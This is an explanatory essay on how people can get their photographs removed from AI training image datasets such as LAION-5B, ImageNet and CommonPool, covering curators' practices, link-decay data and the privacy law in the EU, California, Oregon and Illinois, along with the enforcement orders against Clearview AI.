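A request to remove one photograph can fail at many points. The person has to find the picture, show that it is of them and work out whom to ask. The curator then has to delete it from the official copy, and the website's operator has to take it down. Finally, somebody has to tell the people who already have copies.

### Lapine's medical photographs

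In September 2022 Lapine, an artist who works with AI, searched LAION-5B for pictures of herself. She found two before-and-after photographs of her face that a doctor had taken in 2013. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*, she posted a document on Twitter showing that she had authorised their use only for her own records. The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine assumes somebody then stole the pictures and put them online.

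Lapine had better evidence than most people would, because she had kept a form that limited how her doctor could use the pictures. But the form had no effect on a curator who had never seen it, and the doctor could no longer explain how the pictures had got out.

According to Hong and colleagues, one of LAION's developers answered that the website was responsible because LAION hosted no images. LAION did not host the image files, but it controlled its own table and could have stopped sending new users to Lapine's pictures by deleting their entries.

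LAION already accepted some deletion requests, but The Decoder thought Lapine would have little chance. At the time, LAION said it would act only if an image was linked to identifying data, such as a name, phone number or address, and Lapine's pictures were not. The lack of a name made it harder for strangers to identify her, but it also seems to have disqualified the pictures from removal. Neither account reports that anyone removed them.

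### Searching for oneself

Lapine could look for her pictures because the website Have I Been Trained lets anyone search LAION-5B. Very few datasets have a similar tool.

Exposing.ai, Adam Harvey's successor to MegaPixels, covers six datasets with Flickr photographs, including MegaFace. People can search it by Flickr details such as a username, a photo's address or a tag, but not by face. This works well for people who posted the pictures themselves, but the family whom Jessamyn West photographed eating ice cream would have to know her username. Lapine could not have used the tool.

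LAION offered its own search site, CLIP retrieval, and suggested that people use it to find their pictures in LAION-5B and ask for their removal. A user typed a description, and the site returned pictures that the CLIP model judged similar. This can find a picture with no name attached, but many other people may fit the same description, so the user may have to look through many strangers' faces. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the person isn't in the dataset.

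Hong and colleagues found in 2025 that the retrieval site was offline, but its code was still available to run on a personal computer. Someone collecting other people's pictures is more likely to know how to do that than a patient looking for her own.

Hong and colleagues warn, however, that others can use a public search site like this to gather personal information, and The Decoder notes that entering the name of a disease on Have I Been Trained brings up pictures of patients. A tool that searched by face would be the most useful for somebody like Lapine, but also the most dangerous, because anyone with a photograph of her could use it. Its operators could ask users to prove that a face was their own, but they would then have to collect identity documents from the people the tool was supposed to protect. Exposing.ai's narrower search is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves out most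 people who didn't post their own pictures.

### Asking LAION

LAION seems to have dropped the condition that would have excluded Lapine. According to its current FAQ, *Questions, answered*, EU citizens can request the deletion of an entry if the picture shows them. If the picture shows something else, a name in the caption is not enough unless it comes with other identifying data.

LAION's removal request form is on its privacy policy page. LAION promises to investigate each request and, if it can verify it, to delete the entry from the data on its own computers and from future releases. It doesn't explain what counts as verification. Someone whose face appears without a name might have to send LAION another photograph, or an identity document, to get the first picture removed.

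LAION has to keep some record of the pictures it removes, or they could return the next time it builds a dataset from Common Crawl's old archives.

Hong and colleagues ask how a company could find one person among billions of entries if all she knows is that the dataset might include a photo of her from her blog. If she can supply the photo, the company could look for copies at other web addresses using a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. This wouldn't find other photographs of her.

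LAION gives photographers a different answer. It says that European and German research exceptions allow it to list copyrighted pictures, and that it has no original images to remove. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found "heaps" of his pictures through Have I Been Trained and asked LAION to remove them. Its lawyers replied that "there are simply no pictures that could be deleted" and demanded money from him, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer* (2023).

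Under LAION's current rules, the person in a photograph may therefore be able to have its entry deleted even when the photographer can't. The result could depend heavily on the wording of the request. Someone who writes "please delete my photo" may get the answer intended for copyright owners, when the right request would have been "please delete the entry that shows my face."

### Asking Hugging Face or ImageNet

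Hugging Face distributes many of these datasets, so it is an obvious place to complain. In the spring of 2023, an EU resident with the username alexjc posted a complaint titled *Legal issue(s)* on the public discussion page of a LAION dataset. The user wrote that Hugging Face's legal and privacy team had suggested posting there, that LAION had shown little interest, and that Hugging Face had no page or tool for such requests.

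One person, apparently a Hugging Face employee, replied that the company seemed to be meeting its obligations, but added that they were not a lawyer. Another user claimed that a court had settled the matter in 2019 and tried to attach a document, but the upload failed. Someone eventually closed and locked the discussion without a decision on the request. This is one person's account, and LAION and Hugging Face may have done more in private. Still, alexjc had to ask several people who replied who they were and whether they spoke for either organisation.

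The complaint also raised a technical issue that affects other people's requests. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a dataset, so an entry LAION deletes from the current version stays in the history unless LAION purges it from there too.

Hong and colleagues report that Hugging Face has since connected CommonPool to a tool, made by the company Spawning, that lets people search for their information and remove it. They doubt that this amounts to meaningful consent, because people must first learn that they might be in the dataset and then do the work of finding their own information.

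ImageNet's download page and terms of access give no procedure for removing a picture. The terms let Princeton and Stanford end a researcher's access at any time, but they don't require the researcher to delete anything. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* repeats these terms for the copy of ILSVRC it distributes.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* described the ImageNet team's 2019 plan to let website visitors report offensive categories. That might help someone who objects to a label, but not someone in the background of a volleyball picture. The 2021 removal of person categories did not affect ILSVRC either. ILSVRC still has 1,281,167 training images, the same number as in 2012, and ImageNet describes the set as unchanged. So it seems that nobody has had a training picture deleted from the official archive, even though Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, who conducted the 2020 census, told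 the curators about the covert beach photographs.

### How often requests succeed

LAION's FAQ and privacy policy contain no figures for requests received or granted, and neither do ImageNet's download page and terms. On Hugging Face, the user alexjc claimed that nobody had processed any requests on LAION's datasets in over a year. No one in the discussion confirmed or disproved this.

The best count comes from a request by an organisation rather than an individual. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch confirmed that LAION had removed the photos the organisation had reported, of 720 Brazilian and Australian children, from the new version of its dataset. This is good evidence that LAION can remove particular people when it has a list of their pictures, but weaker evidence about what happens when one parent reports one picture without press coverage. IBM deleted four images from Diversity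 in Faces after a photographer asked it to delete more than a thousand.

Most curators don't advertise a way to request removal. *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023) examined 125 datasets that showed people and came from public sources such as websites and streets. Only three had a removal procedure. Two, Cross-Age Celebrity Dataset and IMDB-WIKI, offered it to copyright owners. The third, a dataset of deepfake videos called Celeb-DF, offered it to the people shown. Its makers invited anyone who felt uncomfortable about their identity appearing in the dataset to get in touch.

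The researchers chose 37 of the datasets for reasons such as popularity or controversy and picked the other 88 at random, so the exact share may differ for datasets in general. Some curators who announced no removal procedure might also agree to a polite email request. But 101 of the 125 datasets included people who were not celebrities or public figures, and very few of those people could have known that writing to the curators was an option.

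### What deletion from a website achieves

If a curator refuses, the person can still ask the website hosting the picture to delete it. The effect on the dataset depends on whether it stores URLs or copies of the images.

After a website removes a picture, new users of a URL table can no longer download it from that site. Earlier users keep their copies, and Scheuerman and colleagues note that researchers often download a dataset once and have no routine for deleting pictures that later disappear from the source.

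When a curator distributes a dataset as an archive of copied pictures, new users don't contact the original website. If someone in an ImageNet picture persuaded Flickr to delete it today, a researcher who downloaded the archive tomorrow would still receive the picture.

| What someone deletes | New user of a URL table | New user of an archive | User with an older copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture on the website | Gets the caption and address, but no picture from that address | Gets the picture | Keeps the picture |
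| Entry or file in the curator's current version | Gets neither the entry nor the picture | Does not get the picture | Keeps the picture |

The table assumes that the dataset has only one copy of the picture.

Pictures in CommonPool gradually become unavailable to new users. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 2.7 million of its 12.8 million addresses (21.4%) failed. All 12.8 million had worked in March 2023, so the sample had lost roughly 1% of its remaining pictures each month, which agrees with alexjc's estimate for LAION's links. The table still contained the captions, addresses and other metadata for the missing pictures.

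Dead or broken links caused 35.4% of these failures, or about 7.6% of all the addresses, and many of those links probably broke because a site had closed or moved its files. More than half of the failures, 1.5 million, were on websites that no longer supplied any of the sample's pictures. The number of failures therefore doesn't show how many people wanted their pictures deleted.

Another 19.0% failed because the website refused access. The researchers could still open some of these pictures by visiting the address by hand, so the websites had apparently blocked the download program. A user with a different program might still get them.

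A website can also keep a picture online but send an X-Robots-Tag with it, a short instruction not to collect the image. CommonPool's download tool follows this instruction by default, and about 51,000 pictures in the sample failed to download for this reason. The tag could suit someone who wants to keep a family photo on a blog, but the website has to add it to every image because the tool ignores robots.txt, the file in which websites usually list their rules for crawlers. Anyone using the tool can also set it to ignore the tags.

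Deletion does not help everyone equally. Image links whose captions mentioned Social Security numbers, credit cards or invoices failed slightly more often than average. Image links whose captions mentioned résumés failed much less often, so the people in those images were less likely to benefit from deletion.

### Telling the people who have copies

LAION says it can't act on past releases that circulate through torrents. It can still tell people what to delete. Its privacy policy says that when LAION has to erase data it made public, EU law requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who hold that data.

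Curators often don't know who has downloaded their datasets. Scheuerman and colleagues found that anyone could download 75 of the 125 datasets they studied without filling in a form. Another 33 required an agreement, so the curators should have had a list of users, but the researchers never came across a published one. Someone who wanted to write to the users would have to ask the curators for the users' names.

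Derivative datasets give a person more teams to contact. DiveFace took its pictures from MegaFace, which had taken them from Flickr's YFCC100M. After the University of Washington withdrew MegaFace, DiveFace switched to the same pictures in YFCC100M. A person who had persuaded only the MegaFace team to delete a photo could have stayed in both other datasets.

A public notice can reach unknown users of a dataset. In December 2023, LAION stated on its website that data protection law required the immediate deletion of any child abuse material from its dataset (LAION, 2023). A similar notice about one person's photograph could do harm, because describing the picture or giving its URL would draw attention to it. Even without a notice, anyone with the old and new versions of a table can compare them to see which entries the curator removed.

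CommonPool's table already includes a code calculated from each image, so curators could publish a list of the codes for removed pictures. Users' software could then delete any picture with a matching code, and people without the dataset would learn almost nothing from the list. However, users could still use the list to look up the removed pictures before deleting them, and models already trained on those pictures would stay the same unless their developers retrained them or tried unlearning.

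### The cost to benchmarks

Curators have one good reason to resist deletions. If one research group tests its software before pictures are removed and another tests afterward, the group with the higher score may have had easier pictures.

PubFig, a face dataset, contained only the URLs of its images, and many of those links stopped working. Scheuerman and colleagues report that a later dataset, FAD, could include only the images still online. Results from that subset are not directly comparable with results from the full PubFig dataset.

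CommonPool has the same problem. It is part of a benchmark in which researchers try to select the best training data from a shared pool. A group that started in April 2025 would have had about a fifth fewer pictures than one that started two years earlier. The missing pictures were slightly larger than the rest, with more faces and higher scores on the curators' measure of quality. A later group could therefore get a worse result with an equally good method.

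But these problems come from large, uncoordinated losses, not from removing a few people on request. ILSVRC's validation set has 50,000 pictures. If its curators removed some of them, the largest possible change in a model's accuracy would be:

number removed ÷ original number of pictures

Removing one picture from the validation set could change a score by about 0.002 percentage points at most. Even if all 61 pictures listed in the 2020 census were in that set, removing them could change a score by only about 0.12 points. Removing a few training pictures should also have very little effect, since blurring the faces throughout ILSVRC barely lowered accuracy.

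Curators could collect requests and remove the pictures together in a numbered release, perhaps once a year, so that everyone switched to the same new version. Researchers could then retest older models, without retraining, on the remaining validation pictures. This wouldn't work for models that nobody had kept, and the curators would have to replace the archives and checksums on every official site. That is little work compared with what the people in the pictures have to do now, and keeping results comparable is a poor reason to continue distributing the beach photographs.

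## What privacy law requires of those who compile, host and use the datasets

In the European Union, organisations must often, by law, delete a person's picture on request. This duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has applied to almost any organisation that collects, stores or shares personal data. The United States has no equivalent national law, so people there depend mainly on state laws, many of which exempt public information.

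Courts have ruled on very few image datasets, so the best guide to many questions is the text of the GDPR. The next best is the opinions of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The board's guidelines show how those regulators are likely to act, but a court can disagree with them.

### When a photograph is personal data

The GDPR covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) list pictures among the data that identify people directly. Hong and colleagues point out that a photo remains personal data even if it is on a public blog or Flickr page.

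Curators have more room to argue that people without names, such as a dog's owner in ImageNet, are not identifiable. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that others are reasonably likely to use to identify them. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that has the key to the code, but not for a recipient that cannot realistically find out whom it describes. The EDPB took account of this ruling in new guidelines on anonymous data, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC.

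The ruling probably doesn't help with clear faces, because anyone can look them up with a face-search engine. The argument is stronger for a blurry spectator at the back of a stadium.

Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, including data about health, religion or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. An ordinary photograph becomes biometric data only when somebody processes it with technology that can single out the person. ILSVRC's pictures therefore don't usually count as biometric data, but a company that uses MS-Celeb-1M to calculate codes for recognising people is probably processing biometric data. The before-and-after medical photographs that the artist Lapine found of herself in LAION-5B are probably health data.

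### Which organisations have to comply

The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. A university that compiles a dataset is a controller, and so is a company that trains a model on a copy, because the company has its own purpose. The EDPB says that each is in principle responsible for its own activities, and that the original scraper is not responsible for the reuse. A company therefore can't answer a complaint about its copy by referring the person to the dataset's compiler, such as LAION.

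Hosting platforms are harder to classify. A host that only stores files on a curator's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties than a controller. But in *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice treated an online marketplace as a controller for a user's advertisement. The advertisement showed a woman's photographs and phone number without her consent and presented her as offering sexual services. The marketplace removed it within an hour, but other websites had already copied it. The court held that such a marketplace must check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them and take measures against copying.

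The marketplace's terms let it reuse advertisements for its own purposes, so the ruling may not apply to a platform like Hugging Face. If it does, checking billions of entries before publication would be extremely difficult. Hosts must also follow the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024 and requires them to provide an easy way to report illegal content. In 2023, the Hugging Face user alexjc complained that there was no page for such requests.

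LAION is based in Germany, so the GDPR covers everyone in its data, wherever they live. In its FAQ, LAION offers removal to "EU citizens", a narrower group than the law covers.

Princeton and Stanford, which distribute ImageNet, are outside the EU, so the GDPR would normally apply to them only if they offered goods or services to the people pictured or monitored their behaviour in the EU. Hong and colleagues suggest that scraping could count as monitoring, as regulators argued about Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces. This argument seems weak for ImageNet, whose makers collected most of its pictures once, years before the GDPR. A European university that downloads ImageNet has to comply with the GDPR either way.

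### Choosing a legal basis

A controller needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent is one of them, but it is seldom realistic for scraped pictures. The EDPB notes that scrapers usually have no contact with the people concerned, and that putting information on an open web page does not amount to consent to scraping.

Private curators and companies mostly rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal ground. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. They must also need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. A public university can't use this ground for its official tasks. If the law makes research one of those tasks, the university would normally rely on the ground for tasks in the public interest.

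Object datasets may have trouble meeting the second condition, necessity. A controller doesn't need personal data if a less intrusive method would work equally well, and blurring every marked face in ILSVRC lowered top-5 accuracy by only about half a percentage point. A curator could argue that even this small loss means blurring doesn't work equally well, but would have to explain why half a point justifies showing the faces in about 243,000 pictures. Face-recognition researchers have a stronger case for necessity because their software can't be trained on hidden faces, but their purpose is also more intrusive.

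When weighing the interests, regulators consider what people could reasonably expect. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone who uploads data to an open platform that warns users about scraping and doesn't prohibit it can expect developers to collect the data. Someone who uses a platform that blocks scrapers and forbids AI training would not reasonably expect this. The boys in the unlisted YouTube video are closer to the second example. Neither example fits the family eating ice cream, who had uploaded nothing.

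In one of the draft's examples, a company collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no measures to protect them or prevent misuse. The EDPB says that this company cannot rely on legitimate interests. In another example, a developer could generally rely on them because it uses only text that people have clearly made public, names its sources, limits memorisation and helps people exercise their rights. The draft has no example of an image dataset. A web-scraped image collection with family photos and résumés seems closer to the voice recordings, though face blurring and filtering count in its favour.

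Some of the EDPB's recommended measures would have taken CommonPool's curators little effort, such as excluding sites used mainly by children and filtering out text in a recognisable format, like Social Security numbers. Others, such as replacing real data with artificial data, are much harder at that scale.

The draft covers only private organisations that scrape or reuse data to train generative AI. It leaves out those that scrape data only to hold it for others, roughly as LAION does, but the GDPR still applies to them. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

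### What counts as research

Researchers get more favourable treatment. In its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (April 2026), the EDPB says that genuine research, including commercial research, can carry significant weight against the interests of the people concerned. Controllers may also keep data longer and reuse data collected for another purpose, as long as they still have a legal basis.

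A project doesn't count as scientific research just because its controller calls it that. A factsheet from the EDPB (2026) lists six signs of scientific research: a systematic method, ethical standards, transparency, independence, the aim of contributing to general knowledge, and the potential to do so. A project that doesn't meet all six can still qualify, but its controller has to justify calling it research. A European project run like the Duke University study, whose team filmed outdoors after its ethics board had approved indoor filming, could have trouble meeting the ethical standards.

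A dataset's research status doesn't automatically pass to others who use it. A university's dataset may qualify, but a company that uses a copy to build a commercial product would have to show that its own work is research.

### Informing people who never supplied the data

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller who gets personal data from a source other than the people it concerns must normally tell them within a month. There is an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. To rely on disproportionate effort, the controller must weigh the effort of telling people against the effect on them of not being told, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards.

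In the EDPB's examples, a developer with 20 years of social media and forum posts, without direct identifiers, doesn't have to contact the thousands or millions of people who wrote them. But a developer who has recent posts from 5,000 people, along with their names and email addresses, must contact them.

ImageNet's curators would have to identify the strangers in its photographs before they could write to them. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, controllers need not identify people just to comply with the regulation. The curators of a dataset like IJB-C, which covers 3,500 individually chosen people, would have a much weaker reason for not contacting them. Jillian York, for example, was easy enough to contact, since a friend found her in the dataset.

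The exception to the notice requirement is mainly for research, archives and statistics. The EDPB warns other controllers not to rely on it routinely, so a company training a commercial model has less scope to use it than a university. If a host counts as a processor, the curator would be responsible for giving notice.

Even when the exception applies, the controller must publish the information, including the legal basis, the kinds of data, the sources and people's rights. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of the web addresses used and, for a company that obtained an existing dataset, a link to whoever scraped it. A URL table is already such a list, but few of the people in the dataset would know how to search it.

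### Erasure and objection

People can demand erasure if, for example, the controller no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully or has no good reason to override their objection. The controller normally has a month to respond.

According to the EDPB, the research exception to the right to erasure applies only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and only with appropriate safeguards. Deleting one picture from ILSVRC seems unlikely to meet that test, since it would barely change a model's score. A curator facing thousands of requests would have a stronger case for refusing.

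People have a separate right to object to the processing of their data. The EDPB says a controller can reject an objection if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest. A university may therefore have a stronger defence than a company selling a product, which would find this harder to show.

Article 11 of the GDPR gives curators another possible defence. If they can't tell who is in a picture, they don't have to answer requests for access or erasure until the person supplies information that identifies them. For someone like Lapine, supplying the picture itself should usually be enough, because the curator can search for copies of it. If the dataset showed her face clearly, the lack of her name or phone number in LAION's table would not have been a valid reason to refuse.

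For sensitive data, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling about search engines. The Court of Justice held that the ban on processing special categories of data applied to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so it did not have to check every page in advance. The board thinks the same reasoning could apply to sensitive data that developers collect unintentionally despite taking precautions, but only if their activity is sufficiently similar to a search engine's. Developers must delete such data as soon as they identify it, including when someone's request gives a plausible indication that the data is sensitive. Lapine's signed medical form would surely give such an indication.

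For a hosting platform, erasure means deleting the entry from old versions of the dataset as well as the current one. If the platform is only a processor, the curator has to instruct it to delete the entry. A company with its own copy has to handle the erasure request itself, whatever the curator decides.

### Telling everyone who received the picture

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller who erases personal data must tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under Article 17, a controller who made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others using it that the person concerned wants links and copies erased.

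The curator can realistically meet this duty by emailing users, if they had to register. Hosts whose users have accounts could email them on the curator's behalf. Nobody can contact the people who shared MS-Celeb-1M through Academic Torrents, so a public notice may be all the law can require there.

A person can also ask who received the data. In *Österreichische Post*, decided in January 2023, the Court of Justice held that controllers must name the recipients if they can, not just describe them as "researchers", for example. A European curator with a list of registered users may therefore have to give that list to someone in the pictures who asks, though the exception for people the curator can't identify applies here too.

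### Models trained on the pictures

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a trained model can fall under the GDPR even though it contains only numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary queries. Regulators have to decide this case by case. Stable Diffusion would be difficult to call anonymous because it can produce near-copies of its training pictures, though only of a tiny fraction of them.

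The EDPB's opinion also covers models whose developers used personal data unlawfully. If the model retains that data and the same company deploys it, regulators should judge the consequences case by case, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. If a different company deploys the model, it should check whether the model was developed lawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach need not make its later use unlawful. Regulators can fine the developer and order it to erase the dataset or even the model.

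In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built with its customers' photographs. The case was easier than one about strangers' pictures from the web because Everalbum had misled its customers.

In its 2026 draft, the EDPB concedes that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, and suggests filtering the model's output, and using unlearning if it becomes reliable. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this admission but objects that the board did not always adjust its requirements accordingly. The objection is fair for a developer who has done everything feasible, but less persuasive for one who skipped filters that were easy to apply before training.

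Courts have dealt with related questions in copyright cases. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures. The same month, a Munich court ruled that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models did count as copies. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court rejected the photographer Robert Kneschke's claim against LAION, which had downloaded his picture to check it against its caption. None of these courts decided what rights the people in a photograph have.

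### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or security cameras. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping of facial images is aimed at companies like Clearview and covers few of the datasets discussed here. ImageNet's makers collected pictures of objects. Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M by searching for particular names, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a search for specific individuals as targeted. The Commission also excludes from the ban collecting faces to train an image generator that doesn't recognise real people. Someone who built a dataset like MegaFace today, by running a face detector over millions of strangers'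 pictures, would be more likely to break the ban. But the Act exempts systems developed only for scientific research, and the ban applies to creating databases, so it may not stop people from sharing old ones.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen several of these rules. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Another, a new Article 88c, would confirm that companies can use personal data to develop AI on the basis of legitimate interests.

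Member states initially opposed both. In April 2026, their draft explicitly rejected the AI article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But in *Digital rulebook* (2026), a Council of the EU press release of 21 October, they announced a common position that includes a version of the article. They kept the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

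Max Schrems's campaign group noyb sees the new article as a gift to large AI companies. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the article would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including the use of decades-old posts by people who were never customers of the company using them. The Council added references to the right to object and to controllers' general duties, but noyb points out that both already apply.

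Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the change less drastically, as permission to train under the existing ground of legitimate interests, with a right to object. If a company no longer had to weigh its interests against those of the people in the data, someone whose family photo was in a training set could do little except object, and would first have to discover that it was there.

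According to noyb, the Council approved the text with Germany's support, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany may have supported the AI article but opposed the package as a whole, since it also objected to the new cookie rules.

The member states also want an exception for sensitive data in AI training. In an earlier note, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed limiting the exception to data that developers collect incidentally, a limit similar to the EDPB's reading of the search-engine ruling. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

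### Public information in California and Oregon

California's privacy law covers large for-profit businesses. Oregon's covers organisations that handle data about at least 100,000 residents, and since 2025 it has applied to most nonprofits that meet that threshold. Hong and colleagues think CommonPool's academic curators were probably outside both laws when they compiled the dataset, but that a large technology company training on it would probably be covered.

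California's and Oregon's privacy laws both exempt "publicly available" information. In California, this includes information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" the person lawfully made public, or that comes from widely distributed media. Oregon's exemption is similar.

Hong and colleagues argue that the exemption for publicly available information can't cover a whole web-scraped collection, because whether an item qualifies depends on who published it and how. A news photo may qualify, but a leaked document or a picture from behind a login page does not. A program that collects billions of pictures doesn't distinguish between them, so its operator has no basis for treating them all as public. They want lawmakers to narrow the exemption to limit indiscriminate scraping.

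Companies have a serious argument that the data they collect falls within the exemption for public information in California's privacy law. The law requires only a reasonable belief that the information was made public, and a page that anyone can open without a password is some evidence that its owner meant it to be public. Search engines, like dataset compilers, could hardly operate if they had to investigate the origin of every item. American courts also strongly protect the use of public information as free speech. Even if some items fall outside the exemption, that doesn't make it unlawful to use the rest.

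The companies' answer is strongest for pictures that people posted of themselves. It is weaker for those of the family eating ice cream or the preschool boys in Perth, which somebody else published. It is weaker still after an audit has found passports and bank cards in a dataset, since a company that has read the audit can't reasonably believe that people chose to make everything in it public. California's exemption also excludes biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge, which would matter for face recognition.

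Hong and colleagues overstate some of the legal protection. They suggest that data may lose California's exemption if someone uses it for a different purpose, but the legislature removed a rule like that in 2019. They also say that a Californian could ask a business to delete a photo it copied from the web, but the state's general right to deletion covers only data that the business collected from that person. Oregon's right also covers data from other sources.

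The warning about children is better supported. Oregon requires consent for using the personal data of a child under 13. The law doesn't treat public information as personal data, but that exemption covers what people publish about themselves, so a company couldn't rely on it for a toddler, who hasn't published anything.

No court seems to have decided this dispute for an image dataset. Individuals can't sue under Oregon's law, and under California's they can sue only over certain data breaches, so a ruling would probably require state officials to bring a case.

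In May 2025, a Canadian judge considered a similar exemption in a case brought by Clearview. Alberta's law let companies use public information without consent but defined it narrowly, with magazines, books and newspapers as examples. The judge ruled that this definition restricted free expression too much, but left the regulator's order against Clearview in place because the company lacked a reasonable purpose for collecting images of faces. The ruling suggests that lawmakers could define public information broadly and still restrict what companies do with it.

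### The Illinois suits over Diversity in Faces

Illinois has the strongest American law protecting people in face datasets. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written permission before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one.

In 2020 two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM under the state's biometric privacy law because the company's Diversity in Faces dataset included measurements of faces from their Flickr photos. IBM argued that the law excludes photographs. That September a federal judge in Chicago allowed most of the claims to proceed, accepting that the law could still cover face measurements taken from a photograph. The ruling did not decide whether IBM had broken the law.

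Vance and Janecyk also sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset. Both companies won in October 2022. The judge in Seattle found that the relevant events had not happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, so the state's law didn't apply. People working for Microsoft had downloaded the data in other states, looked at it and decided it didn't suit their project.

Under these cases, the people in the pictures may have a claim against the company that measured their faces, but not against companies that obtained the measurements elsewhere. The law gives them little help with copies of a dataset, since most of its users are outside Illinois.

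### Orders against Clearview AI

Clearview has scraped billions of photos of faces from the web, and regulators in several countries have ordered it to delete those of their residents. Although its database is a commercial product rather than a research dataset, these cases are the best test of whether deletion orders work.

| Country | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Order to stop collecting and destroy images, 2021 | The regulator ended its pursuit in 2024 |
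| Italy | €20 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | No confirmed deletion |
| Greece | €20 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | No confirmed deletion |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | A tribunal overturned it in 2023; a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back |
| France | €20 million fine and deletion order, 2022 | A further €5.2 million in 2023, because Clearview had not shown that it complied |
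| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine and order to stop, 2024 | Clearview did not file an objection |

The fines and penalties in the four EU countries total €95.7 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and says the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that the company had not stopped its violations, and considered whether it could hold the directors personally liable. Privacy campaigners filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, partly because the fines had achieved little.

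A much narrower early order, issued by Hamburg's regulator in 2021, covered only Matthias Marx, a German who had complained. It told Clearview to delete only the code it had calculated from his face.

American cases against Clearview have changed who can use its database more than what is in it. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union barred Clearview from giving most private companies access. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement, which promised the people whose faces Clearview had scraped a collective stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time, so they gain if the company becomes more valuable. Many state attorneys general had objected that the settlement didn't require Clearview to change its practices.

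Regulators could probably enforce a similar order more easily against a European university or LAION, which have offices, staff and bank accounts within their jurisdiction. But an order to the curator would still leave copies with separate controllers, some of them as hard to reach as Clearview.
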